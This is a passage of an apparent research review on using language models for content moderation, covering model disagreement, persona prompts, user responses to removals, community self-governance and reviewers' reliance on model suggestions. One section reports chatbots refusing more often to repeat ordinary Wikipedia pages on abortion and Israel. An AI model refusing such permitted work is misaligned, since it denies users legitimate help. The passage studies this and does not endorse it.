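Models from different developers seem to disagree more. In the English tests by Sabadin and colleagues, PolyGuard wrongly flagged harmless statements at a rate 35 percentage points higher than Qwen3Guard-8B did, so the two must have disagreed on at least 35% of those statements. In their review of earlier work in *xList-Hate* (2026), Girón, Miralles and colleagues write that language models "often disagree markedly" about the same content. *Model-Dependent Moderation*, by Neil Fasching and Yphtach Lelkes, cited in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Antisemitism* (2025), compares hate-speech detection across systems built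 on language models and describes the results in its subtitle as "inconsistencies".

Even when models disagree with each other, a platform can apply the same judgments to all its users. A company that trained 35 equally accurate copies would probably deploy only one, and the choice could be a matter of luck. That copy would then apply its classifications of contested texts to every user. Gomez and colleagues point out that neither users nor the company can detect this arbitrariness by studying the deployed model alone, because it appears only when someone compares several models.

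A platform could run several copies of the model and follow the majority, which would make its decisions depend less on the random seed. But a vote can't correct errors that most copies share. To correct those, the platform needs human reviewers or a model trained on different data.

### A change in the prompt that accuracy doesn't reveal

A platform can also change a model's decisions without changing the model or the rule. *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues, 2025) tested this by adding political personas to the prompts of six open models. The researchers had each model answer a political questionnaire in the role of each of 200,000 briefly described, invented people, then selected 400 personas per model whose answers were at the political extremes. The models then judged the same posts in those roles.

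On 10,000 general texts, the personas made almost no difference to accuracy. Llama-3.1-70B, Meta's largest model in the test, was right 78.0% of the time without a persona and 78.3% on average with one. The researchers then used 688 Reddit posts that attacked political groups, all of which human annotators had labelled hateful. The same model's results for four of the groups were:

| Group attacked | Flagged with left-wing personas | Flagged with right-wing personas |
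|---|---|---|
| Left-wingers | 61% | 41% |
| Democrats | 65% | 49% |
| Right-wingers | 63% | 76% |
| Republicans | 56% | 68% |

Giving the model a political persona made it more likely to flag attacks on that persona's side. Qwen2.5-32B showed the same pattern, but the small Llama-3.1-8B flagged more attacks on every group when it had a left-wing persona. The researchers suggest that larger models favor their persona's side more strongly, though they tested only three text models from two families, so the difference may have other causes.

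The study shows that a few words unrelated to the rule can change which side the rule protects while overall accuracy stays the same. It doesn't show that models have such a bias by default, and a platform is unlikely to tell its moderation model to play a political extremist. But words that cause such a change could come from the platform or from the instructions that a model's supplier places above the platform's own. An auditor would have to compare matched attacks on both sides to find the change, because a check of overall accuracy would miss it.

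### Changes that nobody announced

A model's behaviour can also change without any edits by the platform. From July to September 2025, Dai and colleagues regularly gave GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek the same 3,121 Wikipedia pages on social issues to repeat. They also ran the pages through OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a separate tool that scores text for categories such as violence and self-harm.

Between 18 August and 1 September, GPT-4.1's refusal rate on Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%, while GPT-5's didn't rise. In early September, GPT-5's refusal rate for pages about abortion rose from zero to 20%, and GPT-4.1's reached 30% the following week. OpenAI hadn't announced a policy change on abortion. The researchers note that Texas was passing a law on abortion medication at the time, but they call any connection speculation.

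These jumps are based on at most ten pages per topic, and two pages account for the rise in GPT-5's abortion refusals. The regular tests also ran each request only once per round, so some of the changes could be due to chance. The 100 repeated runs make chance a poor explanation for GPT-4.1's abortion refusals, which the researchers concluded probably did increase.

OpenAI's moderation endpoint, which it designed for this task, didn't change between public updates. Labels are more likely to change unexpectedly for a platform that gives its policy to a general model through a supplier's online service, because the supplier may update the model without notice. Such a platform could rerun a fixed set of posts every week and investigate any change in the labels. It could also download an open-weight model and keep the same version, although it would then miss the supplier's improvements.

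### Who controls the instruction?

Wisniak argues that a few foundation models now set the norms for speech across much of the internet. Most platforms adapt another company's model because they can't afford to build one, so decisions made during training carry over to all of them. Wisniak gives an example in the interview *Considering the Human Rights Impacts of LLM Content Moderation* (Hendrix, 2025). If Meta treated pro-Palestinian posts as terrorist content when it trained Llama, any platform that used Llama without correcting this would do the same. Users would also struggle to know whom to appeal to, since the platform may not know why another company's model made a decision.

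Wisniak adds that protest and dissent are especially vulnerable because minority views are by definition rare in training data. If so, models from competing companies could make these errors too, since they learn from much of the same text.

This argument is plausible, but its strongest version goes beyond the evidence. Nobody seems to have measured what share of moderation decisions depends on the same few models. The models also give different judgments from one another. A platform can fine-tune a model, or train one to follow whatever policy it receives, as CoPE's developers did. Wisniak accepts that fine-tuning can stop a supplier's decision from spreading. The argument applies best to small platforms that use a model without modifying it.

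On a large platform, policy-as-prompt concentrates power because a few employees can change enforcement for every user by editing the prompt, and no reviewer has to agree. When thousands of people enforce a rule, managers must explain any change to all of them, and some will question it, apply it half-heartedly or tell a journalist. Using a prompt makes it easier to correct a bad rule quickly, but also to hide posts about a strike or a rival company.

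Governments can also exploit automated moderation. Global Network Initiative's *Navigating AI Moderation and the Risks to Free Expression* warns that it concentrates power over how platforms respond to government pressure. Gomez and colleagues recount that in 2022 Brazil's electoral courts ordered platforms to remove posts "similar" to ones the courts had already banned, within one to three hours, or face heavy fines. Platforms can hardly meet such a short deadline without automation, so software determines which posts count as similar.

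A state can also influence the model itself. Chinese law requires AI companies' output to reflect "core socialist values". In the tests by Dai and colleagues, DeepSeek refused about 31% of the pages on subjects heavily censored on the Chinese web, while GPT-5 refused 0.4%. These were chatbot refusals, so they don't show how DeepSeek would moderate users' posts on the same subjects, but a platform planning to use it would have good reason to check.

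### Is a uniform rule easier to correct?

Defenders of uniform enforcement can reply that human moderation was never as open or as varied as this criticism implies. Thousands of human reviewers also apply one company's rules, and their unwritten habits are hard to examine. An auditor can read a model's prompt, swap "Democrats" for "Republicans" in a thousand posts, run the model on both versions and count the differences. The same test would be slow and expensive with human reviewers. After fixing an error, the platform can rerun the model on old removals and restore every post that the error affected.

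Girón and colleagues' xList-Hate makes part of this inspection easier. It replaces the single question "Is this hate speech?" with ten yes-or-no questions, such as whether the text targets a protected group and whether it is hostile. A language model answers each one, and a small decision tree combines the answers. A reviewer can then find the answer that led to a removal. In tests, fine-tuned models usually did better on data like their training data, but the checklist was more robust on other datasets. The answers still come from a language model, though, and the checklist doesn't show why the model classified a particular sentence as hostile.

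The argument that a single model can be inspected is convincing only where someone can actually inspect it. An outside auditor needs the exact model version, the supplier's instructions and permission to run tests, as well as the prompt, because the same prompt can lead to different decisions in different models. If the platform withholds these, outsiders may be unable to check its rule even if it is applied uniformly.

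Uniform decisions can also hide errors. When one forum removes a comment and four leave it up, the difference gives the commenter a reason to complain and the forum a reason to look again. If all five remove it, that sign of a possible error is missing. To look for such errors, a platform can have a different model, or people who haven't seen the verdicts, judge a sample of the same posts, and then examine the disagreements.

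## How do automated decisions affect what people say and how communities govern themselves?

After an automated system removes a post, its author may learn the rule and follow it. The author may also hold back even posts the rules allow (self-censorship), disguise the same message in coded wording, or leave the platform. A platform can easily confuse these four responses, because in each case the user's posts stop being removed.

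The best causal evidence comes from studies of classifiers and simple pattern filters. No large experiment seems to have measured how users respond when a language model removes their posts. The existing results apply to language models only if users respond mainly to the removal itself, regardless of which software did it.

### Learning the rule

*Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) studied 412 million Facebook comments that American adults wrote in English in the summer of 2022. Cheng worked at Meta. A classifier scored each comment for violence and incitement. Facebook hid the comment from the default view if its score passed one threshold, and deleted it and warned the author if the score passed a higher one.

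Comments just above and just below the deletion threshold are nearly alike, so any sudden difference in what their authors did next is probably due to the deletion. This method is called regression discontinuity. The threshold didn't settle every case, since user reports could lead to the deletion of a low-scoring comment and other systems could spare a high-scoring one. The researchers therefore calculated:

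effect of deletion = (jump in later behaviour at the threshold) / (jump in the share of comments deleted at the threshold)

For example, if comments just above the threshold were 40 percentage points more likely to be deleted than those just below it, and their authors wrote two fewer comments afterwards, the effect of a deletion would be 2 / 0.4, or five fewer comments.

For users with no recent violations, deletion had these effects, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

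| Follow-up | Change in comments and posts written | Change in number later hidden or deleted |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | −4.6 (−6.0 to −3.1) | −0.12 (−0.15 to −0.08) |
| 14 days | −5.7 (−9.3 to −2.2) | −0.14 (−0.20 to −0.09) |
| 21 days | −4.0 (−9.4 to 1.5) | −0.20 (−0.27 to −0.12) |
| 28 days | −2.0 (−10.1 to 6.1) | −0.19 (−0.29 to −0.09) |

Users just below the threshold wrote about 13 comments each in the first week, and Facebook hid or deleted an average of 0.23 comments per user. Relative to these averages, deletion cut the number of comments by about a third and later violations by about half. By a rough calculation, violations per comment fell by a quarter, and the rest of the drop in violations came from people commenting less.

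The researchers conclude that deletion deterred users from breaking rules but not from commenting. The finding on rule-breaking is well supported, but the one on commenting is less certain because the 28-day estimate is also compatible with a loss of ten comments.

The study's count of violations is also flawed because it includes only comments that Facebook's systems later hid or deleted. A user who started misspelling threats to get past the classifier would look like one who had stopped making them.

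Hiding a comment had no measurable effect on its author. This may be because only deletion came with a warning, although the hidden comments were also milder. Users probably learn very little from demotion without notice.

Removals by people seem to have similar effects. *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* (2019) examined ChangeMyView, a Reddit debating community with human moderators, and found less toxic language and more engagement after removals. It used a control group of users whose problematic comments stayed up slightly longer, to separate the effect of removal from the effect of having written a bad comment. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues consider their Facebook results broadly consistent with these findings.

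A platform can also explain a rule before anyone breaks it. In *Post Guidance for Online Communities*, Horta Ribeiro, West and colleagues (2024) tested a Reddit feature that checks a draft against patterns written by the community's moderators and displays a message or blocks the post. For example, a community might require every title to end with a question mark. Reddit, which employed two of the researchers, randomly gave the feature to half of 97,616 users in 33 communities and followed each user for 28 days. The share of submitted posts that were later removed fell from 56.5% to 47.3%, and removals by AutoModerator, Reddit's pattern-matching bot, fell by 35%.

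A language model could give this kind of advice on rules that no pattern can express, such as "be kind". But users can learn only from correct advice, and a model's stated reason may not match what led to its verdict. Wrongful removals may also make people write worse. *Antisocial Behavior in Online Discussion Communities* (2015) matched pairs of users whose first five posts were of similar quality. In each pair, one user had at least four of those posts removed and the other had at most one removed. The users with more removals wrote worse in their next five posts. The study wasn't randomised, and moderators may have noticed problems that the quality score missed, but the result is a reason to think that a wrongful removal does more harm than the loss of one post.

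### Self-censorship

Posts that people decide not to write usually leave no record, but in the Post Guidance experiment, Reddit recorded each time a user opened the form for a new post. Users with Post Guidance started 5.7% fewer posts and submitted 13.0% fewer, yet 5.8% more of their posts stayed up.

On balance, the communities didn't lose permitted posts. Some users may have given up on posts that moderators would have accepted, while others corrected posts that would otherwise have been removed. Nobody judged the abandoned drafts, so the experiment can't separate these two effects.

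Deleting comments on Facebook appears to have temporarily reduced permitted speech. In the first week, deleting a comment led its author to write 4.6 fewer comments, but only 0.12 fewer that Facebook hid or deleted, so nearly all of the missing comments would have stayed up. The author may have feared another penalty, been annoyed, or lost interest in the argument.

Other people in the same thread also wrote less. In threads with up to 20 comments, one deletion led to 7.4 fewer comments from everyone else. They probably wrote less because they had one less provocation to answer. Fear is an unlikely explanation, because Facebook didn't show other users that it had deleted anything.

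None of these studies measured self-censorship among people who have never had a post removed but have heard that others have. *Who, Why, and How* (Zhou, Young and colleagues, 2026), a study of Reddit removals, cites earlier research in which people censored themselves because they expected enforcement. On a platform that uses one model for everyone, stories about its mistakes could plausibly spread widely and cause people to avoid whole subjects, an effect that the studies of individual removals would not detect.

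### Coded wording

Telling users which rule their draft breaks helps honest users fix the draft, but also helps others disguise the violation. In the Post Guidance experiment, removals by human moderators didn't fall, although users submitted fewer posts. Among users who submitted at least one post, moderators removed 17.7% more posts from those with Post Guidance. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues suspect that some users changed their drafts just enough to get past both Post Guidance and AutoModerator, which often have similar rules.

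This evidence is weaker than it looks. The feature discouraged some people from posting, so those who still posted may have differed from the people who posted without it. In the same comparison, those who still posted contributed on 29.5% more days. More active users have more chances to break a rule, which could explain the extra removals even if nobody disguised their wording. The experiment gives reason to suspect coded wording, but it didn't examine the wording itself.

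A language model should be harder to evade than a pattern-matching filter, since it can often recognise a misspelled insult. Users would need wording that their readers understand but the model doesn't, and fewer people may manage that. But people whose posts are permitted may also use coded words if they expect the model to misjudge them. If someone in a support group writes "unalive" instead of "suicide", a person searching for help may never find the post.

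### Leaving

The studies of single removals found little sign that people left. In the Facebook study, the estimated drop in commenting shrank after two weeks. On Reddit, users with Post Guidance were active on 1.4% fewer days, a difference that could be due to chance. Marginal Revolution's *The economics of Twitter moderation* (2022) quotes the summary of two experiments by the economist Rafael Jiménez Durán. In one, changing people's beliefs about how much content a platform removed didn't affect their willingness to stop using social media for a while.

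The discussion above concerns people who lost a comment or had to revise a draft. A user whose account the platform wrongly terminates is forced to leave and may lose years of contacts. In their review of earlier research, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues report that banning a whole community reduces its activity and its ability to attract members, but that the people who move elsewhere can form smaller and more radical communities.

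People may also spend less time on a platform when its toxic content is hidden. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) recruited 742 people to install a browser extension. For half of them, the extension used a classifier to hide toxic text on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks, removing about 7% of what they would have seen. This group spent 1.3 fewer minutes a day on Facebook, a drop of 9%, and 1.8 more on other sites, mainly other social media.

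These users weren't necessarily worse off. In a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people, more toxic posts made participants more likely to open the comments, but there was some evidence that they wanted more money to read hateful posts than neutral ones. People can be drawn to arguments they would rather not have seen, so a platform that judges automated moderation by time spent could mistake an improvement for users for a loss.

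### Do users accept decisions made by software?

Evidence is mixed on the common assumption that users would rather have a person judge their posts. Zhou and colleagues cite an experiment by Maria Molina and Shyam Sundar (2022) on moderation by AI with and without human collaboration. Trust depended on the ideas about machines and people that the moderator's label brought to mind. A label such as "reviewed by AI" can therefore raise or lower trust, depending on whether the reader associates software with consistency or with a failure to understand jokes.

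Zhou and colleagues themselves looked at what users did. They collected 11.8 million messages that explained removals on Reddit between 2021 and 2025, and compared users' behaviour before and after. They sorted the senders by username into bots, shared accounts of a moderation team, and personal accounts. For each user, they estimated the probability of self-censorship from how sharply posting fell, and the probability of resistance from how often moderators acted against the user again. Compliance was whatever remained:

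P(compliance) = (1 − P(self-censorship)) × (1 − P(resistance))

On average, users were 7.2 percentage points less likely to censor themselves after a message from a bot than after one from a personal account, and 8.5 points less likely than after one from a team account. Compliance was highest after messages from bots. The researchers suggest that a bot's message feels less like a personal judgment, and that team accounts do worst because users can't tell whom they are dealing with.

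Much of the difference may come from what bots are used for. In the study, 55% of the bots' messages concerned account problems, such as an account that was too new, compared with 15% of messages from personal accounts. A user with a new account only has to wait. Harmful or illegal content was the subject of 0.5% of the bots' messages, compared with 3.8% of those from personal accounts.

The gap remained when the researchers compared removals made for the same type of reason, and it was widest for harmful content. Still, bots may handle the most obvious cases within each type, and they operate in many communities where no personal account left such messages.

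The study also defines compliance broadly. It counts anyone who kept posting and avoided further moderation, which would include a user who switched to coded wording. Its "self-censorship" category includes people who left or who had only one question to ask. The study is good evidence that users don't generally react worse to bots on routine matters, but weak evidence that they would accept a language model's judgment on a political post.

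A specific explanation for a removal seems to help more than a long one. Zhou and colleagues cite research in which a link to general guidelines made a removal seem less fair, while a transparent explanation improved trust. In their own data, messages that gave causes and reasons were associated with less resistance. Longer, more elaborate messages were associated with more resistance, especially for harmful content, but they may not have caused it, since moderators might write more to users who are already causing trouble. The researchers also urge caution in interpreting the resistance results in general, because most users never had another removal.

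Molina and Sundar found that letting users give feedback to the system increased their sense of control. That is a benefit, but users might feel better about an appeal even if it only reruns the model and corrects almost nothing. Satisfaction surveys should therefore be reported separately from counts of wrong removals reversed on appeal.

### What communities gain

The strongest argument for automated moderation is that it can act before an insult starts a fight. In the Facebook study's shorter threads, when the first borderline comment fell just below the deletion threshold, Facebook later hid or deleted an average of about 1.5 comments per thread. Deleting the first borderline comment reduced that number by 0.95, mostly because other participants broke fewer rules. A volunteer who found the comment the next morning would probably have been too late to prevent those violations.

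Seeing less abuse also seems to make people less abusive. In the browser-extension experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues, users who saw less toxic text wrote text that was 30% less toxic on Facebook and 25% less toxic on Twitter. The extension never hid users' own posts, so they weren't responding to being punished for what they wrote.

The people under attack may benefit most from moderation. In the other experiment by Jiménez Durán, reporting hateful posts on Twitter didn't change how active the posters were or how likely they were to post hate again, but the people they had attacked became more active. Measuring free expression only by counting removed posts would miss this gain. The experiment covered people who were still on Twitter, so it doesn't show that moderation brings back those who have left.

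Groups with few moderators need automated help. *Altruism as Infrastructure* (Taposhi, Anwar and colleagues, 2026) describes a Facebook group for Bangladeshis who want to study abroad. The group has about 226,900 members and 30 volunteers, or roughly 7,500 members per volunteer. The volunteers also screen for scams and answer questions about visas. In the Reddit experiment, other users reported posts 9.4% less often when the person posting had Post Guidance, so moderators had fewer reports to review.

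Software can also protect volunteer moderators from the people they moderate. In *Creating Group Rules with AI* (Nayak, Shahid and colleagues, 2026), administrators of WhatsApp groups in India discussed letting an AI assistant warn members who broke a rule. A woman who ran a large group of mostly male computer science students said she would use it for members she didn't know, because they might harass her if she wrote to them herself. Others liked the idea of an AI "bad cop" that could correct an elderly relative without causing a family quarrel.

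### Do volunteers stop learning about their community?

Many online groups write and enforce their own rules. Neumann and colleagues argue that policy-as-prompt could weaken this self-government even if the model made few mistakes. Volunteers who apply a rule notice where it doesn't fit, discuss the hard cases and revise it. If a model applies the rule, they lose the chance to do this and learn from it.

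Volunteers may then reword the rules to suit the model instead of the members, and have to reword them again when the supplier updates the model. They may also keep the prompt secret to make evasion harder, so members can no longer read the rule that actually governs them. The paper is a conceptual argument and presents no new data.

Research suggests that volunteer moderators learn about their communities by reviewing reported posts. Bajpai and Chandrasekharan (2025), in *Think about it like you're a firefighter*, surveyed 110 Reddit moderators about the queue where they review these posts. Some used it to spot patterns across the community. Most regularly left it to read the surrounding conversation, the user's history or past decisions, which is presumably how they learn who is joking and which arguments keep coming back. But others treated the queue as a daily checklist, and they might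 lose little if a model cleared part of it. The survey didn't test whether moderators who review more posts know their communities better.

The WhatsApp study shows how administrators gain such knowledge from incidents in their groups. Nayak and colleagues asked 20 administrators to write group rules with Meta AI, the assistant built into WhatsApp, and then to react to mock-ups of AI enforcement. One woman who ran a group for buying beauty products had banned foreign phone numbers after a suspicious account posted a link and members worried about their order data. An assistant that knew only the group's name would not have suggested that rule.

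Meta AI usually produced 12 to 15 formal and rather general rules. Some were useful. For example, it suggested keeping audio messages short and clear in a support group for people with albinism, which affects vision. The administrator hadn't thought of that. But the AI's lists could miss rules that groups already had, because some administrators forgot to mention them. One left out a ban on sexual content that he had introduced after an incident. If the AI had handled that incident, he might not have known that the group needed the ban.

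Other administrators used their experience to correct the assistant. One, who ran a neighbourhood group, changed a complete ban on business promotion so that residents could advertise. Several wanted to discuss AI suggestions with co-administrators or members first. Administrators of small groups of friends often saw no need for written rules, and one expected his friends to mock him for posting any.

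This suggests that a community can draft rules with AI without weakening its self-government, as long as people who know the group edit the draft. It is weaker evidence about letting a model enforce the rules, because the administrators only imagined doing that, in sessions of about an hour. The assistant also ran on Llama 3.2, which is now an old model.

Moderators were already adapting rules to software before language models. According to Nayak and colleagues, some Reddit moderators required captions on images so that AutoModerator could process them. A language model that can interpret images might let them drop such a rule, but language models could also add pressure to change other rules. For example, OpenAI's advice to leave words like "usually" out of prompts pushes communities to replace discretion with exact limits, and some will find that their old rule worked better because it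 was vague.

Volunteer moderators seem to care most about having the final say. Taposhi and colleagues interviewed 17 moderators of the study-abroad group and found that human judgment remained central to how they kept members' trust. The paper also cites interviews with 26 moderators of Facebook groups, who cared more about controlling the final decision than about a tool's accuracy. However, the study-abroad moderators had 5 to 17 years of experience and learned their community long before language models could moderate it, so their interviews can't show what a newcomer would learn today.

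Neumann and colleagues' argument is therefore plausible but untested, and it applies mainly when the model acts alone. They recommend that models only assist people. A compromise requiring less human work would be for volunteers to decide a random sample of cases before seeing the model's decision, including cases the model classifies with high confidence. This would give volunteers some practice and let the community measure the model's errors.

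### Why the long-run effects are unknown

The longest follow-up in the Facebook and Reddit studies is 28 days, and the browser experiment lasted six weeks. These periods are too short to measure effects on a community's rules, volunteers and reputation, which change over years.

Another reason is that researchers usually randomise individual users. In the Post Guidance experiment, people with and without the feature posted in the same communities, where their posts competed for attention and users could imitate each other. If the feature changed a community's habits, it changed them for both groups, so comparing the groups would miss it.

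Independent researchers can rarely do better, because they can't change how a live platform moderates. *Outer Limits* (Mao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) introduces a browser tool that inserts experimental posts into a participant's view of Reddit. The tool keeps the participant's votes and comments from reaching the real site, which protects the community but also prevents it from reacting.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Chhabra, De and Duskin, 2026) used a browser extension to test different ways of ranking feeds on Facebook, X and Reddit. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension between July and September 2024, only 5,294 still had it in January, and those who remained may not have been typical users.

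Platforms could run longer tests themselves, but Horta Ribeiro and colleagues say this is ethically difficult because a control group without moderation would expose people to threats, and malicious users could exploit it.

### A staggered rollout across communities

A platform could avoid leaving anyone unprotected by introducing the model in different communities at different times. Communities still waiting would keep their volunteers and existing tools and serve as the control group.

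Suppose 300 self-governing communities agree to take part. The platform sorts them into sets of six that are similar in size, subject, language and use of automation, then puts each set in random order. The first five communities adopt the model at three-month intervals, and the sixth waits three years. The sixth has to wait that long because the comparison ends when the last community adopts the model. If all six adopted it within 15 months, the experiment couldn't measure effects that take two years to appear.

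In half of the sets, the model would remove posts by itself. In the other half, the same model with the same prompt format would only recommend decisions, and volunteers would make them. Comparing the two halves would directly test the argument about lost practice, because the software would be the same in both.

The analysis could estimate, for each community c in month t:

outcome(c, t) = usual level of c + effect of month t + effect of k months with the model + chance

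The month effect accounts for events, such as elections, that influence every community. The model's effect may grow or fade, so it depends on k, the number of months since adoption. Each adopting community should be compared only with communities still waiting to adopt the model. If the analysis used early adopters as controls for later ones, a still-growing effect among the early adopters could hide the effect on the later ones.

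The outcomes should not depend on the model's own verdicts:

| Question | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Do users learn the rule? | Share of posts that break it, as judged by people who haven't seen the model's verdict |
| Do they censor themselves? | Permitted posts on sensitive subjects, and abandoned drafts if authors consent to share them |
| Do they use coded wording? | Disguised violations among posts left up, as identified by people who know the community's slang |
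| Do they leave? | Activity after a removal, activity of people targeted by abuse, and surveys of those who stopped posting |
| Do they accept the decisions? | Ratings of the same decisions under different labels |
| Does the community still govern itself? | Who proposes rule changes and why, how many volunteers stay active, and how well they judge past cases |

For the ratings, the platform could use the method from *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (2022). In that experiment, American Facebook users saw posts with randomly assigned outcomes and were told whether paid contractors, an algorithm, a panel of experts or a jury of users had decided. Because the outcome and the stated decision-maker vary separately, researchers can distinguish distrust of the process from dislike of the result.

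The number of communities matters much more than the number of users. Members of one community resemble one another, so a thousand of them provide less information than a thousand people from different communities. With m users in each community and a correlation ρ between members' outcomes, the useful sample is approximately:

total users / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

The Post Guidance experiment had 97,616 users in 33 communities, or about 2,960 per community. If Reddit had randomised whole communities instead of individual users, a correlation of 0.01 between outcomes for users in the same community would have reduced the effective sample size to about 3,200 users. The example therefore uses 300 communities instead of 33.

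Overlapping membership would still be a problem, because a user whom the model drives out of one community may carry the argument into another that has not yet started using the model. The platform could reduce this by giving communities with many shared members the same start date. It would also have to keep the model's version fixed, or at least record every update, because a change by the supplier could otherwise look like a change in the community.

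The communities would also be volunteers, and those most suspicious of AI would probably decline. The results would show what happens to groups that choose a language-model moderator, but the effects might be worse in groups where a platform imposes one.

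## How does a model's suggestion change a human moderator's decision?

A language model's recommendation can change a human moderator's decision even when the moderator has the final say. It can prevent a mistake the moderator would have made or, if the model is wrong, lead them to misjudge a post they would have judged correctly on their own.

The news site's rule probably allows the comment that a politician "called refugees 'vermin', and people clapped", because it is a quotation. A reviewer opens the case, sees the model's verdict of "hate speech" at the top of the screen, and removes the comment. The removal alone doesn't show which of at least three possible reasons led the reviewer to agree with the model, and researchers need a different observation to detect each one.

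### Anchoring, automation bias and persuasion

Anchoring happens when the first answer a person sees draws their own answer towards it. In this case, the reviewer reads and considers the whole comment, but starts from "hate speech" and looks for something that rules it out. Nothing clearly rules it out, because "and people clapped" could be approval. If the screen had shown "no violation", the same reviewer might have left the comment up. To detect anchoring, researchers can give randomly chosen reviewers opposite suggestions about the same post. Anchoring is the likely cause if the reviewers' answers shift towards the suggestions even though they all read the post carefully, and if the answers shift just as far when the suggestion comes from a colleague.

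Automation bias means accepting a machine's output without enough checking, including when it is wrong. For example, a reviewer may hardly read a comment because the model has been right all morning. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) similarly defines "overreliance" as relying on AI "without adequate verification, supervision, or critical evaluation". To detect automation bias, researchers can add posts to the review queue that the model got plainly wrong and that the same reviewers nearly always judge correctly without its help. If reviewers approve the wrong verdicts within a second or two, without opening the surrounding conversation, they aren't checking.

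A fluent explanation can persuade even a reviewer who is paying attention. For example, a model might flag a comment with the explanation that it "repeats a dehumanising comparison and presents the applause as approval". Researchers can test for such persuasion by keeping the verdict the same and varying the explanation. If reviewers accept a wrong verdict more often when it comes with well-written reasons, the reasons persuaded them. *ComplLLM* (2026) includes an experiment with a suitable design, in which participants judge whether a chatbot's reply is toxic, sometimes with no help, sometimes with only an AI's label, and sometimes with a short note on a relevant pattern in the reply, such as "promotes violence".

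All three can affect the same decision. A hurried reviewer may also accept a verdict because it comes with an explanation, without reading the explanation. That would be automation bias, though it looks like persuasion.

### What a high agreement rate can hide

Suppose a model decides 1,000 yes-or-no cases and gets 10% of them wrong. Two reviewers have the same error rate on the cases they judge, and their errors are independent of the model's. The first judges every case alone, while the second accepts the model's answer without checking it in 80% of cases and judges only the rest.

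| | Judges every case alone | Accepts 80% unexamined |
|---|---|---|
| Model errors caught, out of 100 | 90 | 18 |
| Correct model decisions wrongly changed | 90 | 18 |
| Agreement with the model | 82% | 96.4% |
| Override rate (share of model decisions changed) | 18% | 3.6% |
| Errors left if the reviewer's answer is final | 10% | 10% |

The careful reviewer agrees with the model when both are right or both are wrong, which happens in 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of cases. The other reviewer agrees in 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.82 = 96.4% of cases and misses 82 of the model's 100 errors.

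High agreement between a model and a reviewer doesn't show that the model is right. If the model and a careful reviewer each independently made mistakes in 2% of cases, they would agree about 96% of the time. A reviewer who approves most of the model's suggestions without checking them could produce the same rate, so a manager who sees only the agreement rate can't tell the two situations apart.

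In the last row of the table, a careful reviewer who is no more accurate than the model, and always has the final word, corrects 90 errors and introduces 90 new ones, so the total stays the same. The benefit is that the platform can use the disagreements to identify cases that need another look. If a third person with the same 10% error rate decided the disputed cases, the final error rate would fall to 2.8% with the careful reviewer but only to 8.6% with the other reviewer.

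Real reviewers would probably catch fewer errors than this, since people and models tend to misjudge some of the same posts.

### Suggested labels change what people choose

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured how much a model's suggestions shift people's labels. They registered their plan in advance and collected over 7,000 annotations from 410 crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online. The workers tagged excerpts from community conversations, mostly about health and vaccination in New York, with themes such as "mistrust or skepticism". This wasn't content moderation, but like many moderation rules, the tags leave room for interpretation, and people who worked independently often disagreed about them.

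The control group saw no suggestions. The other workers saw tags from GPT-4 in one of three forms:

- a list headed "Suggested tags"
- the same list headed "Suggested tags from AI"
- tags already highlighted in the form that the worker had to fill in.

Five workers tagged each of 200 New York excerpts, and a tag counted if at least three of them chose it. The researchers repeated parts of the experiment with another model, Llama 3.1, and with conversations from Boston.

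GPT-4's suggestions didn't save time, although they had been expected to. Workers spent an average of 54 seconds on each New York excerpt without suggestions and 66 to 79 seconds with them. Workers who saw suggestions also had to rate them, which may account for some of the extra time, so the result is better read as no gain in speed than as a delay. These workers nevertheless felt they understood the task better and were more confident in their answers.

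Their labels also moved much closer to GPT-4's. The crowd chose 40% of GPT-4's tags without suggestions and 81–87% with them, depending on the form. The share of GPT-4's tags that all five workers chose rose from 8% to 38% when the form had those tags already highlighted.

This looks more like anchoring than automation bias. With suggestions, the workers were no faster and failed comprehension questions at about the same rate. Telling them that the tags came from AI made little difference, so special trust in machines probably wasn't the main cause. But the questions were easy, and a worker can spend a minute on an excerpt without thinking hard about it, so the suggestions may still have made the workers less careful.

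Some of the shift may come from suggestions acting as reminders rather than from bias, since someone choosing from 20 tags can easily overlook one that fits. The suggestions also direct five people to the same few tags, so more tags get the three votes they need. A moderator who only has to decide whether a post breaks a rule has less to overlook, so the experiment may overstate how far a suggestion would shift that decision. Schroeder and colleagues add that crowdworkers may be especially easy to influence, and that people with expert knowledge or ties to the community might resist more.

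### Reviewed labels can inflate a model's score

The suggestions also raised the models' measured accuracy in the experiment. GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 when the researchers graded it against tags that people had chosen without help, and 0.79 when they graded the same answers against tags that people had chosen after seeing its suggestions. Llama's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same comparison. For one tag, about trust in community organisations, GPT-4's score rose from 0.28 to 0.82.

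The same thing can happen on a platform that shows its labellers the model's verdict before they judge a sample of removed posts. The model appears more accurate when the labellers check less carefully. In the worked example, the model is right 90% of the time. It would appear to be right 82% of the time if graded against the careful reviewer's answers, because that reviewer's mistakes count against it, and 96% of the time if graded against the other reviewer's answers.

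Testing a different model on those labels may not solve the problem. Llama's tags matched GPT-4's with an F1 of 0.62, closer than either model's tags came to the unaided crowd's. Labels that people chose after seeing GPT-4's suggestions would therefore probably inflate Llama's measured accuracy too. If a platform trained its next model on such labels, that model would pick up some of the previous model's tendencies, and the platform's records would list the labels as approved by people.

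The suggestions also changed what the conversations seemed to be about. Unaided crowds found people "basing decisions on data" in 4 excerpts, while those shown GPT-4's list found it in 19. Nobody established which count was right, and the unaided workers may have missed some. But a platform that started showing its reviewers suggestions could report a sharp rise in one kind of abuse even if what users posted hadn't changed.

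### One recommendation or arguments for several

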